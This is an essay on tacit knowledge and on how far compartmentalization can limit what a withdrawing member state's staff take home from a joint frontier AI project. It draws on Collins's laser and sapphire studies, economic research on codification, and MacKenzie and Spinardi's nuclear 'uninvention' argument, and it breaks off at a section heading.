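# Tacit knowledge and what compartmentalization can protect in a joint frontier AI project

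## What a departing member state could take from a joint AI project

In a joint AI project, several states together fund, staff and govern the building of frontier AI models, meaning models at least as capable as the best of their time. A state can leave such a project, as it can leave most international bodies. The departing team, meaning the researchers and engineers who go home when their state withdraws, can return their badges and laptops but will keep whatever they remember.

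Some of what a project's staff know is explicit knowledge, which someone has put into words, symbols or files that others can copy without meeting the person who made them. The rest is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could, and which people pass on mainly by working together. A project can use compartmentalization to try to limit what departing staff take with them, dividing the work so that each person learns only what their own job requires. How well this works depends on the type of know-how, and building a frontier model requires several very different types.

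### How a frontier model comes about

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, consists of a design and a very long list of numbers. The design, or architecture, determines the calculations that turn input text into a prediction of what comes next. The model learns the numbers, called weights, during training. Its developers store them in a file, which is enough to run the model. The source code consists of the programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it.

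Pretraining comes first and usually takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. Developers collect trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software computes a loss, which for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The simplest update rule is new weight = old weight − η × slope of the loss, where η is the learning rate.

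The symbol η stands for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before or during training, unlike the weights, which training produces. Another hyperparameter is the batch size, the number of examples the model sees per step. A learning rate that is too high can make the loss shoot up and ruin the run, and one that is too low wastes weeks of expensive computing. Good values change with the size of the model, and no team can afford to try many of them at full scale, so engineers experiment on small models and extrapolate. Hyperparameter lore is the set of working rules, often unwritten, for choosing these settings and for rescuing a large training run that goes wrong.

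Training data matters as much as how fast the model learns. A data recipe is the choice, filtering, mixing and ordering of that data, including the methods for making synthetic data and training tasks. It specifies, for instance, which web pages to discard, how much code to mix with ordinary prose, and which material to save for the last part of training.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or finish a piece of work. Developers teach it to do so in post-training. They first train the model on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a second model that imitates human preferences, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. A large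 part of a modern data recipe is inventing thousands of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, with graders that give high scores only to attempts that succeed.

Throughout this work, teams evaluate the model to measure what it can do, where it fails and whether it has dangerous abilities, and they use the results to decide what to change. To deploy the model, engineers add safeguards, put the weights on machines that serve users, and watch how people use the system. The failures they see often shape the data for the next model.

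Every stage requires research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. Even a well-funded laboratory can test only a fraction of its ideas, and small experiments can mislead because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Somebody has to decide which results to believe before the project commits months of computing to them.

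*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research institute RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The term excludes weights and raw data, but it would include much of a data recipe and much hyperparameter lore. Source code is one of the places where insights are found. Weights are a single digital object that a project can lock up, but insights are scattered across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some can be passed on in a short conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen.

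Research taste does not fit that definition well, because it is more an ability to find new techniques than a technique someone could disclose. The setting also differs, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are concerned with unauthorized disclosure and adversaries of increasing skill. A departing team has not stolen anything, because the project deliberately showed its members the material and paid them to understand it.

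### Proposals, and one laboratory on the way

States usually pool their AI efforts to gain scale. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities on its own, but several together could preserve some technological independence.

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan for a joint AI project in *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The plan is modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together. Member states would control the institution, starting with those of the EU and the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including roughly €25 billion for data centres.

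The project would have full and partial members. Full members would pay substantially more, vote, and have access to models in the upper security tier. Partial members would see only less sensitive work, such as products that run in the cloud and basic research without security implications. The leadership would assign each research programme to the upper or lower security tier once the programme had passed a three-month trial.

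These tiers sort states by how far the others trust them when they join. They offer little protection if a full member leaves later, because its people will by then have worked in the upper tier for years. Such a departure is plausible. In discussing long-term funding, the Centre for Future Generations points to the original CERN, where states commit for at least seven years and are then, in theory, free to withdraw.

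The blueprint also has conflicting aims for know-how. It proposes involving partner countries during development partly so that scientists and engineers will bring techniques back to their home institutions. Inside the joint institution, sharing information would be the default, and hiding it without a clear security reason could end a programme. Yet the Centre for Future Generations also lists unauthorized technology transfer among the breaches serious enough for expulsion. An engineer who goes home and uses what she learned could be doing what the blueprint intends or committing a breach, depending on whether anyone had authorized it. Expulsion is also a peculiar remedy, because it stops further learning but recovers none of the knowledge already gained and sends home the people who hold it.

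On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission. The launch statement, the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a research laboratory that pools public computing capacity and private investment. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

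The timetable has probably slipped already. In *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, Bertuzzi (2026) described a European Frontier AI initiative, driven by France, Germany and the Commission, that was due to launch in late March 2026. That initiative looks like the same project under an earlier name.

It is less clear whether EFAI will ever train a frontier model of the familiar kind. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists reinforcement learning, AI agents, physical AI and world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment behaves) as early priorities. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from another outlet's report, also mentions new architectures. It gives a figure of 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips used for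 most AI training. If that figure is right, it equals about 11,400 GPUs running day and night.

Europe plans far bigger machines than that, but not for a joint model. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU is offering companies €10 billion towards seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Companies bid to build them. The public money goes to shared hardware, so a state that left would have no team of model-builders to recall.

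No joint AI project appears to be training a frontier model as of December 2026, and nobody has yet seen a national team leave one. The evidence therefore has to come from AI companies, whose researchers leave to join rivals or found their own firms, and from older technologies, above all nuclear weapons, where states worked together and experts later went home. Neither comparison fits perfectly. A researcher who changes companies often joins one that already has the chips, the code and several hundred competent colleagues, which a departing national team may lack. A would-be nuclear power needs plutonium or enriched uranium, for which AI has no close equivalent, although chips come nearest.

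### A project of five states

Suppose five member states run a joint AI project with 1,000 staff in five compartments. The architecture group designs the model, and the data group specifies its training data. The pretraining group sets the hyperparameters and manages the main training run. The post-training group makes the resulting model useful and evaluates it. The infrastructure group maintains the chips, the networks and the software that connects them. One state then withdraws, and twenty of its researchers go home, where they have a tenth of the project's computing power.

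Twenty people are 2 per cent of the staff, but what they know depends on where they worked. If the compartments are equal in size and the twenty were spread evenly, four come from each group of 200, and together they have seen some of every part of the project, though none of them has seen all of it. If all twenty worked in pretraining, they made up a tenth of that group and may know next to nothing about the data.

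An international project has reasons to spread each country's staff evenly across its teams. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary on the planned European laboratory, suggests teams of mixed nationality so that resources go to the best projects, and cites CERN, which has 24 member countries and more than 100 nationalities among its researchers. A side effect is that every member state has someone in every compartment. Compartmentalization limits what each person learns during the project, but it does not stop people from the same country from combining what they learned after it ends.

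Having only a tenth of the project's computing power would also put a hard limit on the departing state. A training run that takes 90 days on all the project's machines would take 900 days at home if the team used its chips equally well. The team could instead stop after 90 days, but it would have done only a tenth of the computation.

According to the same Centre for Future Generations commentary, the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, a tenth of today's frontier budget is what the frontier spent about 1.8 years ago (log 10 ÷ log 3.5), so the state would be roughly that far behind in computing power if cost is a fair stand-in for it. The true hardware lag would be somewhat shorter, since chips also get cheaper, and it would lengthen if the state did not keep buying them. How much the twenty get out of their hardware depends on what they remember,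 and a team that repeats none of the project's expensive mistakes could do a good deal better than the figure suggests.

### Three questions to ask of each kind of know-how

What a departing member state could take depends partly on what its people can remember. Nobody memorizes hundreds of billions of weights, so the weights can leave only as a copy of a file, and a project can guard files. A learning rate is only a few digits, so anyone who has seen it can remember it. People can remember other things in part. For example, a researcher may remember the main proportions of a data recipe but not its thousand filtering rules.

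Portability is how well know-how works in another organisation with different people, machines and data. A remembered learning rate, for example, was chosen for a particular model size, dataset and batch size. At a tenth of the scale it may be wrong, and the rule the project used to choose it would be more useful. Portability also depends on computing power, though more for some tasks than others. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a state that could not repeat the project's pretraining might still be able to use the project's model weights.

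Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central organizing principle for protecting insights, and the stricter of their five security levels would substantially restrict ordinary research practices. But compartmentalization can only keep information from people who do not need it for their work. The project can hide the learning rate from the data group with little disruption, but not from the four pretraining engineers who set it, who are among the twenty people returning home.

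## Tacit knowledge: what it is and how it passes between people

The four pretraining engineers who go home know much more than the settings they chose. Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, made the general point that "we can know more than we can tell". He had political reasons for making it. As Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Polanyi opposed state planning of research and argued that scientists' knowledge was so personal that no state could possess it. A state can still use that knowledge, however, by employing the people who have it.

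Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to topple to the right turns the handlebars to the right, which sends the bicycle round a curve and brings it upright. For a steady turn, tan θ = v² ÷ (g × r), where θ is the angle of lean, v the speed, r the radius of the curve and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A rider leaning 5 degrees at 18 kilometres an hour has to follow a circle with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius is about 7 metres. Few cyclists have seen the formula, and a beginner who has memorized it will still fall off.

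Polanyi's bicycle example shows that people can do something without being able to state the rule, and that the rule alone does not help a beginner much. It does not show that the rule can't be stated, since Polanyi stated it. Cyclists may follow no hidden rule and have only trained their reflexes, in which case "tacit knowledge" names their ability without explaining it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the British sociologist Harry Collins attributes the difficulty of using the rule to the bodies humans happen to have. On the Moon, he says, a bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider might have time to apply the rule. If he is right, the bicycle is a poor guide to work at a keyboard, where people usually have time to look up a rule.

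### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from telling it. Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could tell but doesn't, perhaps because it is a secret, or because it never occurs to them that the other person needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in balancing on a bicycle or hitting a tennis backhand (an example from the blog Commoncog). Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living or working in that community. Cycling in city traffic requires it, because riders have to know what local drivers expect of them.

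Collins stresses that any real craft mixes all three. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but in his view it cannot judge how far a loaf can fall short of the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard is social.

Building AI models takes little somatic knowledge. The technicians who install and cable the chips need some, but almost everyone else works at a screen. An experienced engineer may see at a glance that a loss curve is about to go wrong. That is something like a bodily skill, but she can save the curve and show it to a colleague.

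Relational tacit knowledge is plentiful in any large project, and compartmentalization creates more. If a project bars the data group from reading the pretraining group's log, its contents are explicit knowledge for the people who wrote it but relational tacit knowledge for everyone else. Collins finds this kind less interesting than collective tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks it deserves more attention because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is. That line moves when a team leaves the project, because its members are then free to compare notes.

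Collective tacit knowledge in an AI laboratory would include a shared sense of how much checking a surprising result needs, or of which failures are normal. Piore's *Tacit knowledge and future work debate* describes teams in software programming and fashion design that share knowledge they cannot put into words, though it leaves open whether anyone could codify it. What happens to such knowledge when a few members leave is less clear. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's 2010 book on tacit knowledge, reports that Collins locates collective knowledge in society and sees individuals as depending on it, a claim Taber questions. On that view, a departing researcher is like an emigrant who still speaks her language well but has fewer people to speak it with, so her usage slowly goes out of date, though a group of emigrants who settle together will keep their language current for longer than one living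 alone.

### What scientists learn by visiting each other

Collins first worked on these questions in the early 1970s, before he had heard of Polanyi, by asking how physicists learned to build a new laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) follows the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had one running early in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

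In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Whether a laboratory's laser worked was an unusually clear test of whether the knowledge had reached it.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Of the twelve main links Collins drew between laboratories, four involved someone moving for a long stay. He also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both failed.

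Some of this was deliberate. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that the work was done, but never enough for others to repeat it. Scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask left without the information they needed. Collins also suspected an unwritten rule that visitors could memorize what they saw but not photograph it.

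Often, though, the hosts themselves did not know what mattered. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold it close to the laser's top electrode. People who had only the circuit diagram, which shows connections but not distances, put it on the bench, the sensible place for it. This required a longer wire, which had too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current) for the laser to work.

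Documents could also make a job seem harder than it was. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckons that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

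It is a small study of a new field, and Collins admits that he chose a case likely to show the effect. He also accepts that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building a later design. Secrecy and rivalry make it hard to tell how much of the missing knowledge anybody could have written down. Taber's summary of the 2010 book treats this sort of laboratory craft as collective, but Collins has since said that a lot of what the laser builders lacked was relational. If so, franker and longer articles would have supplied much of it, one piece at a time.

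Collins's second case, described in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), is a measurement that a team at Moscow State University had reported for about twenty years and nobody in the West had managed to repeat. The team measured the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals, which is higher the more slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. The Russians reported values of up to 400 million, while no Western group got beyond about 50 million until 1999. A vibration at frequency f shrinks to 37 per cent of its starting size in a time of Q ÷ (π × f). At 40,000 vibrations a second, typical of the crystals in these experiments, this takes 53 minutes with a Q of 400 million and less than 7 minutes with a Q of 50 million.

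Physicists wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, so groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow all tried to measure a high Q in it. In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group carried on alone for three weeks with a crystal he had left behind, tried twenty ways of suspending it, and measured a Q of about 20 million. Checkhov later looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and in June, after another week of work, they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group soon repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

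The Glasgow physicists learned several techniques from Checkhov. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they did. One of the Moscow group's books contained a drawing with a short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic. In trial runs he settled for a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time of two and a half hours and allowed more attempts. He used fine Chinese silk where they had used steel piano wire, and greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some of the Glasgow physicists had suitable skin for this. Above all, they learned what they called patience. Where they would have accepted a value after a morning of consistent results, Checkhov kept making tiny adjustments for days.

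Collins identifies five kinds of knowledge that pass between laboratories: tricks that people conceal, details that one side does not realize the other needs, things one can point to but not describe, habits whose importance neither side has noticed, and abilities that nobody can explain, such as speaking a native language. He found examples of the first four but not the fifth, because the physicists in Moscow and Glasgow already shared the same general training. Engineers in a joint AI project would also share their general training, so most of what they learn from each other is probably knowledge that someone could eventually write down.

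Patience may be the easiest of these lessons to take home. Collins compares it to riding a bicycle: people who believed that anyone could learn in a minute would fall off a few times, conclude that cycling was impossible and give up. The visits had also persuaded the Glasgow group that the Russian results were real, long before the group could reproduce them, so they kept trying. An engineer who has watched a training method fail nine times and work on the tenth can remember without any documents that it is worth a tenth attempt.

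### Knowledge that is not worth writing down

Economists have objected that the usual definition of tacit knowledge, which Carrigan (2007) quotes in *Learning to build the bomb*, lumps together what people have not written down and what they cannot write down. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that codification (turning what people know into documents, formulas or code) costs money, and that much so-called tacit knowledge is just knowledge that nobody has had good enough reason to write down.

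Suppose an engineer would need ten working days to write up how she rescues failing training runs, and the document would save each newcomer two days. It would have to help five newcomers to make up for the time she spent writing it. If her group hires three people a year and new hardware makes the advice obsolete within a year, writing it would be a waste of time. The knowledge then stays in her head, although she could have written all of it down.

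Cowan and colleagues add that outsiders may see tacit knowledge where there is none. A group that never opens its manual may look as if it works by instinct, even though its members learned the manual years ago and now take it for granted. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* discusses Paul Duguid's reply that people need some knowledge to use a manual at all. If they got that knowledge from another manual, they needed further knowledge to read that one, and the chain has to end in something they learned without a text.

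*Analysing Tacit Knowledge* contains an answer to the economists, though Collins does not address them there. He accepts that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge. But he says nobody can explain collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", although he does not rule out that some genius will. He also points out that knowledge someone will write down next year is still tacit today, and until then it passes between people as tacit knowledge does.

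For a joint AI project this second point probably matters more than the philosophical one. When a member state leaves, what counts is how much the project has written down by that date. The economists are right that this depends partly on choice and budget. AI work also leaves a fuller written record than laser-building did, since the code, settings and logs of a training run are already files. But the files often lack the reasoning, such as why the team ignored one warning sign and stopped the run for another.

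Equipment can also replace tacit knowledge. Dennis describes the early years of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, when each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into machines, so a laboratory today only needs someone trained to use the machine. Similarly, when engineers build hard-won AI tricks into the standard software for training models, people who use the software no longer need to learn those tricks themselves.

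### Measuring know-how in Swedish industry

In *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, a reprint of a 1993 article, Kogut and Zander (2003) tried to measure how far people can write down different kinds of know-how and whether the differences matter. They studied 35 major Swedish innovations, among them a ball bearing, a milk sterilizer and a telephone exchange, by sending questionnaires to engineers who knew the history of each product. Companies had transferred the ability to manufacture these products to foreign sites 82 times, half to wholly owned subsidiaries and half to licensees, joint ventures and other outside partners.

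Kogut and Zander measured codifiability, teachability and complexity. For codifiability, they asked the engineers how far they agreed with statements such as "someone could write a useful manual for the manufacturing process". For teachability, the statements included ones about whether new staff could easily learn the work by talking to skilled employees or from a complete set of blueprints. Complexity was the combined importance of four types of process: changing a material's physical properties, shaping it, cutting it to size and assembling the parts. Kogut and Zander put the answers to each question on a common scale and added them up.

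Kogut and Zander found that companies were more likely to transfer know-how to their own subsidiaries than to outsiders when it was harder to codify, harder to teach or more complex. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in codifiability roughly halves the odds that the transfer goes to a subsidiary. An equivalent rise in teachability has about the same effect, while one in complexity nearly doubles the odds. They attribute this to the habits and vocabulary that people in one company share, which let them pass on things they could not easily explain to strangers.

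These are engineers' opinions about their own products, and Kogut and Zander had no data on how capable the recipients were. Only 12 of the transfers were to joint ventures, the sample's closest match to a joint AI project. The results became weaker when Kogut and Zander counted joint ventures together with the subsidiaries. Kogut and Zander suggest that two partner companies' knowledge remains partly separate even when they set up a venture together.

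A companion paper by the same two researchers, *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* (1995), found that companies moved a manufacturing capability abroad faster when it was easier to codify and teach. Zander and Kogut had worried that such capabilities would also be easier for rivals to copy. But the time rivals took to imitate a product depended instead on how widely the manufacturing process was already known among competitors and whether the innovating company kept improving the product or the process. If AI is similar, a departing team's knowledge loses value as the project it left advances, even if the team remembers all of it.

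Transferring technology costs money even when both partners are willing. Kogut and Zander cite the economist David Teece's 1977 study of 27 projects, in which transfer made up between 2 and 59 per cent of total costs. The cost fell with each further transfer and was lower when the recipient had more experience.

### What the recipient must already have

Experience matters because people learn new things by connecting them to what they already know. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use that term for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than those who didn't.

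Cohen and Levinthal argue that an organization's absorptive capacity depends not only on its members' abilities but also on how well they communicate and whether they know who else knows what. Knowing who knows what is close to what the sociologist Benjamin Sims calls transactional knowledge, the knowledge of how groups of specialists coordinate their work. If one brilliant researcher returns to colleagues who lack the background to follow her, they will therefore be unable to use most of what she tells them. Cohen and Levinthal also argue that a firm that neglects a field early on may find it very hard to catch up later. A state that sent all its best people to the joint project and kept no laboratory of its own could have the same problem when they returned.

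Their concept concerns knowledge, but a recipient of AI know-how also needs equipment and money. A team that knows how to manage a run on 50,000 chips but has only 5,000 can make little use of that skill.

Know-how therefore varies in two distinct ways, codification and portability. Codification is how much of it exists in words, symbols or files when someone leaves. Portability depends on the destination as well as on the know-how itself, so the same technique can be portable to one member state and useless to another. The physics laboratories and research organizations described above include examples of each combination.

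| Know-how | Codification | Portability |
|---|---|---|
| PCR, once manufacturers had built it into a machine | High | High |
| Equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes | High | Low, for a laboratory that took the tolerances literally |
| Making small adjustments for days before believing a low Q | Low | High |
| Knowing which colleague to ask about an odd result | Low | Low, unless the colleague comes too |

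### The thief and the leaver

A thief who copies a project's files gets only what someone has written down. His lack of tacit knowledge hinders him, as it hindered the physicists who tried to build a laser from journal articles. A colleague who learned by doing the work takes that knowledge with her when she leaves. Hiring people for their tacit knowledge is an old practice. Dennis writes that when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron (an early particle accelerator) in Washington in the 1930s, he brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it, even though Berkeley had published many papers on the machine. Carrigan describes a similar pattern in nuclear programmes, whose first scientists often trained abroad and then came home.

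Because of this asymmetry, a joint AI project whose staff write little down leaves less for a thief to take, but it depends more on the memories of people whose governments may call them home.

Hackers working for an outside state might make an exact copy of every program, setting and log belonging to the pretraining group of the five-state project. If their state already has a laboratory that trains large models, its staff will understand most of what they read and can fill many of the gaps from experience, so the project gets little protection from the fact that some of its knowledge is tacit. A state with no such laboratory could run the same code and see the loss fall for a month before something went wrong. The log might show that the project's engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model on day 31, but it probably wouldn't include their reason for ignoring a similar wobble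 on day 12.

The four pretraining engineers who go home without any files have to rewrite the training software, which could take them months, and they will have forgotten many of the exact settings. But they remember how the project found those settings, and can repeat the small experiments on their own machines. They also know which promising ideas failed, and they have seen the whole thing work. They don't know about the things they never had to notice. If the infrastructure group's software had been quietly replacing faulty chips throughout the run, training at home would keep stopping and none of the four would know why, because that never happened in the project. Collins found the same problem among the laser builders, who could not pass on what they had not realized was important. Compartmentalization makes this more likely, because it stops engineers from learning what their own success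 depends on.

A liaison officer from the same state has spent four years attending meetings and reading reports from all five compartments, but has never trained a model. Working alone, she could probably build very little, even though her access might make her look more dangerous than any of the engineers. She is in much the same position as the people who had all the particulars of the laser but could not help anyone build it. What she takes home amounts to an incomplete copy of the documents, so her lack of tacit knowledge hinders her almost as much as it would a thief. She becomes far more useful if she sits down with the four engineers, because they would understand what she had only read, and she may have seen a line about faulty chips in the reports.

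## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

A document lasts as long as somebody stores it, but a skill is lost if the people who have it stop using it or die without teaching it to anyone. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists of technology MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to the nuclear bomb, an invention that most people consider permanent. They disagreed with defence scholars who had compared the discovery of the bomb to the discovery of fire and concluded that nobody could undo it.

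Their argument has four premises:

1. Designing and building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as documents.
2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, mostly through shared work, and fades when people stop practising.
3. If all design and production stopped for long enough, the people who had the knowledge would die without training successors.
4. A later generation would then have to re-create what they knew, which need not be any easier than creating it was the first time.

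MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that the gap would have to last about two generations. The drawings and reports would survive, and a state could still get nuclear weapons, but only by redoing much of the inventing. They call this uninvention. MacKenzie illustrates it with a world without car factories, petrol or roads, where nobody alive has driven but the libraries still have books on motor mechanics (quoted in Ritchie 2023, *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*).

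The argument is conditional. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not discuss whether such a long gap is likely or desirable. Most of their article is about whether bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge. Their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs, from interviews with later designers, and from the slow progress of other states' programmes.

### What Los Alamos still had to learn

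In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five introductory lectures to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the American laboratory in New Mexico. The lectures contained an essentially complete idea of an atomic bomb and much of the physics in quantitative form. Some measurements were missing, but the physicists felt they could already predict roughly how powerful the weapon would be. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought the rest would be easy once somebody had produced the nuclear material.

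The people planning the laboratory also expected the job to be small. In May 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, guessed that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn John Manley, an experimental physicist, drew up plans for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, which Oppenheimer enlarged only slightly. Less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, nearly eighty times the 38 physicists and assistants Manley had planned for.

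Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of at the reactors that made it. Most of the rest came from practical problems that the planners had thought simple. The scientists had hoped to order one major component from the armed forces, but nothing suitable existed, so they designed most of it themselves. They had to learn how to refine and shape metals that almost nobody had handled, and build instruments to record events too fast for existing ones. They hired an entomologist and other biologists, who were used to working with tiny samples. A group of women, many of them scientists' wives, spent weeks working through a single mathematical model on mechanical calculators, with one person adding, another multiplying and another cubing.

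In the first half of 1944 the laboratory discovered that plutonium from reactors differed in a crucial respect from the small samples it had tested earlier. It had to abandon one of its planned weapons, and colleagues had to persuade Oppenheimer not to resign. The alternative relied on a field the physicists knew less well, and their work was at first too formal and mathematical. They got most of their physical intuition for the problem from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience in the field.

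Taylor's help is a good example of tacit knowledge passing between people. Only knowledge that was never written down supports the argument for uninvention, and much of the other evidence from Los Alamos is weaker than it looks, because the scientists often lacked knowledge that nobody yet had. The discovery about plutonium caused months of trouble, but a physicist could write the result down in a line, and anyone who read it would avoid the same crisis. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the missing knowledge might have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They doubt it, though they note that historians of the project had not been looking for an answer to this question.

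### What designers meant by judgment

By the late 1980s American weapons designers had been writing down what they knew for more than forty years, so any knowledge that was still tacit had remained so despite a long effort to codify it. Between 1989 and 1991 MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, both designers and computing specialists, about unclassified aspects of their work. Design had become more routine, and some people in the laboratories found it dull. Designers relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, based largely on undisputed physics.

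Designers did not trust the programs by themselves. One interviewee reckoned that a program explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers therefore corrected their programs against full-scale nuclear tests, and would not use a new program until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's measured energy came within 25 per cent of it.

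Designers used what they called judgment to cover what the programs missed. This meant an experienced person's feel for what will work, which parts of a program to believe, and how much it matters that a weapon has aged or that a factory has made a part slightly differently. When a factory found a nick or scratch on a component, for instance, it asked the designers whether the part was still usable. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, were answering 150 to 200 such queries a month for each weapon system.

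One designer had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working beside senior colleagues. Interviewees said that a physicist with the right background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to about seventy. Designers also judged ideas as a group, with senior colleagues reviewing every proposal. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that about one idea in twenty reached a nuclear test.

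Nuclear tests were expensive and politically sensitive, and they gave designers limited information. Instruments inside the device would have stopped it from working, and the blast destroyed those nearby, so several theories could fit the same result. AI researchers can record almost anything during a training run, so they should be able to write down more of their judgment than weapons designers could.

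The interviewees had an interest in stressing judgment. The laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only people with testing experience could keep weapons reliable helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computing specialists, who had a professional reason to defend the programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge.

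A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, in which a small error could cause failure. A larger, cruder weapon tolerates larger errors, so its designers may need less judgment.

Livermore's early years offer some evidence. When the laboratory opened in September 1952, its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first left its tower standing. It had no successful test until March 1955. However, its scientists had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so the failures may have been due as much to ambition as to missing know-how.

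Older interviewees also remembered that when testing stopped for three years from 1958, some senior people left and younger ones began to believe whatever results the programs produced. After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many of their weapons. The programs still ran as before, but the staff had become worse at judging when to doubt them. This was a particular problem because people who lack that judgment feel more confident.

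### What MacKenzie and Spinardi concede

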